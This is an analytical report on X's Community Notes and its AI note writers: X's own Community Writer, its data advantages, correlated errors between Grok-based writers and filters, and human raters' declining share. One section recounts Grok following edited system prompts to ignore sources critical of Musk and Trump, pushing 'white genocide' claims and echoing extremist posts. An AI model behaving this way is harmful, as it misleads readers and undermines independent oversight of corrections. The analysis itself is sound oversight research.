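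Propaganda in training data is harder to remove because a model learns from it before anyone asks a question. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These articles are a tiny share of an archive that adds about two billion pages a month, but they could matter on subjects that few other sites cover.

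DFRLab's tests don't establish its claim that these articles will "almost certainly" distort future models. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its content. The model completed an older RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word when given the opening sentence. But it could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A model that can reproduce an article also may not repeat its claims when asked an ordinary question.

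Developers can filter propaganda out of training data, and journalists can fill the gaps it exploits. NPR reports research by Morgan Wack and others in which fact-checking articles greatly improved models' answers once the articles were in the training data. For a new claim, a fact-check that search tools can find immediately is more useful, since a model may not be trained on it for months.

All these audits tested chatbots. A planted story has to pass more checks to appear in a Community Note than in a chatbot's answer, but raters may not recognise a propaganda site, especially if it looks like a local newspaper.

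### Requests for checks

A group could also use note requests to direct AI note writers to its opponents' posts or to fill a feed with posts that don't need notes. A few dozen such posts would take up a noticeable share of the smallest feed, which gets about 430 posts a day. Users can also suggest sources with their requests, which gives unreliable pages another way to reach the models.

No investigation appears to have documented a coordinated campaign of note requests on X. The closest known case is Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that flooded analysts with requests to debunk stories, according to Alyukov and colleagues. Such requests waste fact-checkers' time even if every resulting check is accurate, and debunking an obscure story can bring it to more people.

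X limits misleading requests by checking requesters and their past requests, and raters still have to approve any resulting note. A group may therefore be able to make an AI writer work on pointless requests, but it would find it much harder to get a false note shown. Requests also can't remove a post from the feeds if other users want it checked.

The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, the chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones, and 24% when the user demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often for these demands as for neutral questions, while Grok's citations hardly changed. Someone who shares only a chatbot's answer can hide how slanted the question was.

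### Open data and secrecy

Nudo and colleagues used X's public code and data to test the influence of very active raters. The code and data also helped Selvam and colleagues find a weakness that X then addressed. Attackers can study them too, but X publishes ratings with a 48-hour delay, which makes it harder to follow a vote as it happens.

The delay also limits outside researchers. Most of a post's reposts usually come well before 48 hours have passed, so researchers can document a campaign against a note but can rarely expose it in time to help readers. X could give vetted researchers faster access, but it would then have to decide who qualifies.

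The public data don't include contributors' names or employers. X gives contributors pseudonyms, which help protect volunteers from harassment but can also hide conflicts of interest. Indicator traced the most active Community Notes account to Web3 Antivirus, a security startup that automatically posts notes about cryptocurrency scams. The notes may well be useful, but other contributors could not tell from the pseudonym that a security company was writing them.

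Keeping a scoring system secret would make sophisticated attacks harder to plan but would do little against simpler ones. Shadow of Ezra didn't need to understand the scoring formula to ask its subscribers for votes. CJR found the appeal because it was public on Telegram, and X's rating data can help researchers look for groups that organise in private. Truong and colleagues could not run their tests on Meta's or TikTok's system because neither company provides the necessary data or code. Outsiders would have little chance of detecting five accounts that worked together to hide notes on Facebook.

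## Who controls the checking when the platform runs the writers

X's pseudonyms also hid who ran the most productive AI note writers. In autumn 2026 it emerged that X operates six accounts that write nearly all the AI notes on its platform and more than half of the notes readers see. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but X's models now choose many of the posts to check and write many of the notes that raters consider.

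### How X's role came to light

X opened AI note writing to outside developers in September 2025, and journalists assumed that outsiders were doing most of it. That autumn, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that any user with a verified phone number and email address could make a bot. X gives each account a bird name, so other contributors could see that an account was automated but not who ran it. The bot that Mahadevan built at Poynter, for example, writes as Kind Raspberry Chickadee, and people know it is his only because he says so on his page.

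In May 2026, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* said that power over the programme was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Its reporter spoke to several current and former X employees, and Keith Coleman, who leads the product, sent a comment. The description fitted some bots, such as those run by Mahadevan, DiResta, Young's team, and Li and Bakker.

Around the start of October, X's Community Notes team published a paper on the Community Writer, along with the program's code. DiResta and two journalists at Indicator write in *Briefing* (2026) that these documents and a thread by Jay Baxter, the team's head of engineering, showed for the first time that X operated the bots behind most published notes. The code lists the bots' accounts, so outsiders can match them to the public data.

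In September 2026, the six accounts wrote more than 90% of all notes by AI writers and 55% of all Helpful notes. The winter figures in the table come from an Indicator article about the chatbot study by Renault and colleagues.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of Helpful notes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All AI writers | 11% |
| First weeks of January 2026 | All AI writers | About 18% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
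| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% |
| September 2026 | X's Community Writer | 55% |

Since the Community Writer alone reached 52% in June, X was probably already behind most of the eight accounts that Indicator counted in May.

### Cost, data and speed

DiResta and her co-authors say that X's AI writers aren't necessarily better than the rest. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of the notes by X's writers become Helpful. Other leading AI writers do about as well, and some of the most prolific human writers do better. The article attributes much of X's lead to advantages that outsiders would struggle to match.

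One difference is money. The Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts in June to get roughly 3,600 Helpful notes. Mahadevan estimated that his bot cost about $0.08 per attempt with an expensive model. At that price, the June drafts would have cost about $19,000, and the Community Writer probably uses more computation per draft. X runs its own models on its own systems, whereas a volunteer has to pay for every attempt.

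X also has cheaper access to evidence. Posts on X are among the sources notes cite most often, because the context that corrects a post is often in another post. X's engineers can search posts for free, while DiResta would have to pay for access to X's data or for Grok.

X gives more access to writers whose notes succeed. A writer can see live counts of the ratings on its notes only if its Helpful notes have outnumbered its Not Helpful ones by at least 100 over the last 90 days. A writer with a hit rate of 10% needs 1,000 notes to reach that level. The Community Writer uses these counts to delete failing notes, while smaller writers must rely on public data that X releases after 48 hours. Writers must also meet the same threshold to get the XXL feed, where posts arrive earliest.

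Based on Miller and colleagues' figures for June, at least 58% of the Community Writer's submissions came from the two largest feeds, compared with about 5% for all other AI writers. Seeing posts earlier helps the Community Writer write first. When X's accounts and another AI writer both propose notes on a post, X's note comes first about 90% of the time, according to DiResta and colleagues.

X also runs several accounts. In June the Community Writer submitted roughly 1,430 notes a day, nearly three times the 500 that one account may submit. Miller and colleagues say they use several accounts to test new features without disrupting the main system. But this means the limit on each account doesn't cap how many of the programme's notes one operator can write.

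None of this makes the notes bad, and readers benefit from having more of them. But X's share of the notes isn't evidence that its writer outcompeted other writers on equal terms.

### One company at nearly every step

X's parent company, SpaceXAI, makes Grok and runs Community Notes. Its models are now involved in every step between a user doubting a post and a correction becoming visible.

| Step | What the company's models do | What people do |
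|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Grok replies publicly when users tag it | Ask, and judge the answer themselves |
| Choosing posts | A prediction model decides which posts the Community Writer researches | Request notes and suggest sources |
| Drafting | Two versions of Grok write the Community Writer's notes, and Grok drafts collaborative notes | Write their own notes, run other bots, suggest changes |
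| Screening drafts | Several models, including another version of Grok, block most drafts | Nothing, on the Community Writer's drafts |
| Approving notes | A model withdraws notes that seem likely to fail | Rate the notes, which X's published formula then scores |

DiResta and her co-authors write that X, after handing power to its users, has "ended up reclaiming much of that power." This is true of the power to set the agenda, because raters can't approve a correction that nobody has proposed. X also controls how many corrections there are. If it switched off its six accounts, as many as 55% of new Helpful notes could disappear until other writers filled the gap. X has not regained the power its staff had before 2021 to label a post without anyone else's agreement.

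The arrangement also differs from the earlier plan. Li and colleagues, who included Baxter, Coleman and Miller from X's team, proposed an "open ecosystem" in which notes by people and by different models would compete for approval. They hoped that drafts from language models would offer raters a wider range of perspectives than a single human writer could. If one operator writes more than 90% of the AI notes, its choice of models, instructions and training data will shape nearly all of them. People still add variety, including notes on posts that no AI writer covered.

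The steps can also feed back into one another. A question to Grok can lead the Community Writer to a post, and the reply bot can then cite the resulting note. An accurate note improves Grok's answers, as happened with the fake airport video. But if a version of Grok wrote a mistaken note, a reader who asked the reply bot about it might think two independent sources agreed.

### When the writer and the filter share a blind spot

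A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Two versions of the same model learned from much of the same data and often find the same web pages, so they may make the same mistakes, which engineers call correlated error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of them are wrong, and two filters each miss 20% of the wrong drafts they check. In the left column of the results, the filters' mistakes are independent. In the right column, half of the wrong drafts rest on a mistake that the writer and both filters share, so neither filter catches them.

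| Stage | Wrong drafts left, independent errors | Wrong drafts left, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 100 |
| After one filter | 20 | 60 |
| After two filters | 4 | 52 |

In the second case, adding more filters could never bring the number below 50. Running one filter several times has the same limit. The Helpfulness Rejector's five runs on each draft smooth out random variation but can't correct a factual error that the model repeats in every run.

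The collaborative note wrongly confirmed the Los Angeles rumour, and a filter searching the same news sites could make the same kind of error. Nobody outside X can measure how often the Community Writer and its filters share an error, because X doesn't publish the drafts that the filters block or the filters' judgements on the drafts they pass.

Checks that use different evidence should share fewer errors. For instance, the Community Writer's screenshot check could catch a mistake a writer made by relying on a text description. X could also use another company's model as a filter. This would probably help, but it wouldn't catch every error. In Full Fact's tests, models from three companies all accepted the same fake picture of a Ryanair plane.

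Human raters are the most independent check in the system if they look at the evidence themselves. A rater who asks Grok whether a Grok-written note is accurate adds little independent checking. Notes from outside bots and volunteers also make the checking more independent, because they give raters an alternative to compare with X's version.

### When the operator changes the instructions

A language model's answers depend partly on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator can change at any time. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder of xAI, the company that then ran Grok, said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

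That May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on X. The company said someone had made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's prompt, and it began publishing its prompts so outsiders could see future changes.

Other changes were official. In July 2025, the company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days, the bot was praising Adolf Hitler in replies. The company apologised and blamed a separate update that had reintroduced old instructions for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. It said the underlying language model had not caused the problem.

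The same week, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was polarisation driven by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The New York Times later reported that Grok's answer the next day was low birth rates, a subject Musk often raises. The question is a matter of opinion, but the episode shows that Musk could get an answer he disliked changed overnight.

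These cases are more than a year old and concern the public reply bot, not the Community Writer. They still matter for fact-checking because Musk takes part in the disputes. DiResta writes that Musk frequently amplifies conspiracy theories about elections, and he helped spread the Los Angeles rumour. A newspaper owner can also pressure a fact-checking desk, but the owner of a model can change thousands of verdicts with one edit, without persuading any journalists.

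Requiring approval from raters on both sides offers some protection. If X instructed the Community Writer to slant its notes towards one party, raters on the other side would probably reject many of them. But raters can't detect notes that are missing. Suppose the Community Writer drafted notes on 80% of one party's misleading posts and 40% of the other's. Even if every visible note were accurate and broadly accepted, the corrections as a whole would favor the second party.

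No published study appears to have tested the Community Writer for this kind of bias. The available evidence doesn't suggest that X protects its owner's side. AI accounts wrote 13 of the notes on posts about the Los Angeles rumour, and some were probably X's own, since the Community Writer produced most AI notes at the time. Renault and colleagues also found that Grok rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, despite Musk's politics. A proper test would compare the misleading posts that the Community Writer corrected with those it skipped. Approved AI writers with access to the same feeds could collect the posts, but professional fact-checkers would have to judge which were misleading.

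### Are people still taking part?

Human approval constrains X only if enough people keep rating notes. Few published figures show how many contributors were active each month in 2026, so researchers have to infer changes from notes and ratings.

Raters as a group have kept up their effort but have not expanded it to match the growing supply of notes. Arora and colleagues measured a 1.59-fold rise in notes and a 35% fall in ratings per note between late 2025 and early 2026, which together imply about 3% more ratings in total.

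The Community Writer takes up less of raters' effort than its output suggests. In June its notes each received about 40% as many ratings as other notes, probably in part because it deletes failing notes early. The share of notes without a verdict has also been fairly stable for three years, according to DiResta and her co-authors.

More ratings would help only some of these notes. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum needed for Helpful status. The other 46% had enough ratings, but the raters did not agree.

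The figures for human writers are more worrying. Readers see many more Helpful notes than before AI writers joined, but X's accounts wrote 55% of them in September 2026, and everyone else wrote about 16% fewer per day than a year earlier. The actual fall may be slightly smaller, because the newest notes had had little time to collect ratings.

AI notes may have caused some of the decline by getting to posts first, but the programme was already declining before the first AI writer joined. Indicator argued in January that AI notes had partly hidden this decline and might also make people less motivated to contribute. The figures fit both explanations. To tell them apart, X could keep the Community Writer off a random selection of posts for a month and count the human notes on those posts.

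Losing human writers would probably hurt notes on some subjects more than others. Miller and colleagues say that people's notes often do best on subjects that change quickly or need "nuanced awareness", and those are hard for a model to research. People who stop writing notes might also get worse at spotting bad ones, but none of these studies tested for this loss of skill. Few contributors qualify as top writers, so losing even a small number of experienced people could matter.

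Miller and colleagues on X's team write that people find it satisfying when a note they rated goes on to appear, and that this happens more often with the Community Writer's notes. They suggest that this may help keep volunteers but give no retention figures.

Li and colleagues proposed other ways to make the work manageable. Models could help people research and draft their own notes, so that people would still do more of the writing. X could also attach an approved note to other posts that make the same claim, so that raters wouldn't have to judge the same correction repeatedly. But the software might put a note on a post that only looked similar, a use nobody had approved.

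### X's defence

X's main answer is that the power to write notes is separate from the power to decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues call it a founding principle that users, "not the platform or an AI", control what appears. Coleman made the same promise when X announced AI writers in 2025. According to TheWrap's *X Says AI Will Create, But Never Rate, Community Notes*, he said models "make mistakes, they hallucinate things, they can be biased".

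Outsiders can largely check whether X promotes or suppresses notes by hand, because X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, which researchers can use to calculate which notes should have appeared. But X also writes the scoring rules, and a change to them could affect thousands of notes without anyone overriding individual results.

X also says it gives its own writer, the Community Writer, no special treatment. The bot runs outside the company's internal systems and follows the same rules as outside bots, from the entry test to the scoring of its notes. This doesn't contradict DiResta's complaint about unequal access, because two developers can follow the same rules while one pays for searches and computing that the other gets for free.

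The company's third argument is that its system is open. It released the Community Writer under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the code. The release includes the full prompts for the writers and filters, and the training code for the models that choose posts and delete notes. But Miller and colleagues don't list CN Grok or the Helpfulness Rejector among the models they released. Outsiders can therefore read the prompts X gives these models, but they can't rerun the models to find out how training has changed their behaviour.

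X says that its notes respond to users' requests and ratings, and that they add to human work by covering many posts for which no person had proposed a note. X's team calls human contributors the "core and ultimate authority". X also plans a public forum for comparing methods of AI note writing, which could help outside developers show that their bots are better.

The argument about approval is the strongest of these because the public data support it. X's argument that writers compete fairly is weaker. Its own figures show one operator submitting far more notes than any single account could, with access that few others have earned.

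### What outsiders can see at X and Meta

X's openness is also why its critics know so much. DiResta and her co-authors could calculate the six accounts' share because X had published the notes, their statuses and the list of accounts. X could have made this easier by naming the operator of each AI writer from the start. Raters can't tell from a label reading only "AI" whether a university, a campaign group or X itself wrote the note.

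Meta provides much less data. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) examined the November midterms, the first nationwide US vote since Meta dropped its American fact-checkers, but could study only notes that had already passed. Researchers would therefore find it much harder to discover whether a few accounts were writing most of Meta's notes.

Meta has an outside reviewer, the Oversight Board. The board's 2026 recommendations concern Meta and don't directly address a platform that writes its own notes, but its request that researchers get access to data applies equally to the drafts that X's filters block. If X released a random sample of those drafts, with the reason for each rejection, outsiders could tell whether the filters also remove accurate notes on particular subjects.
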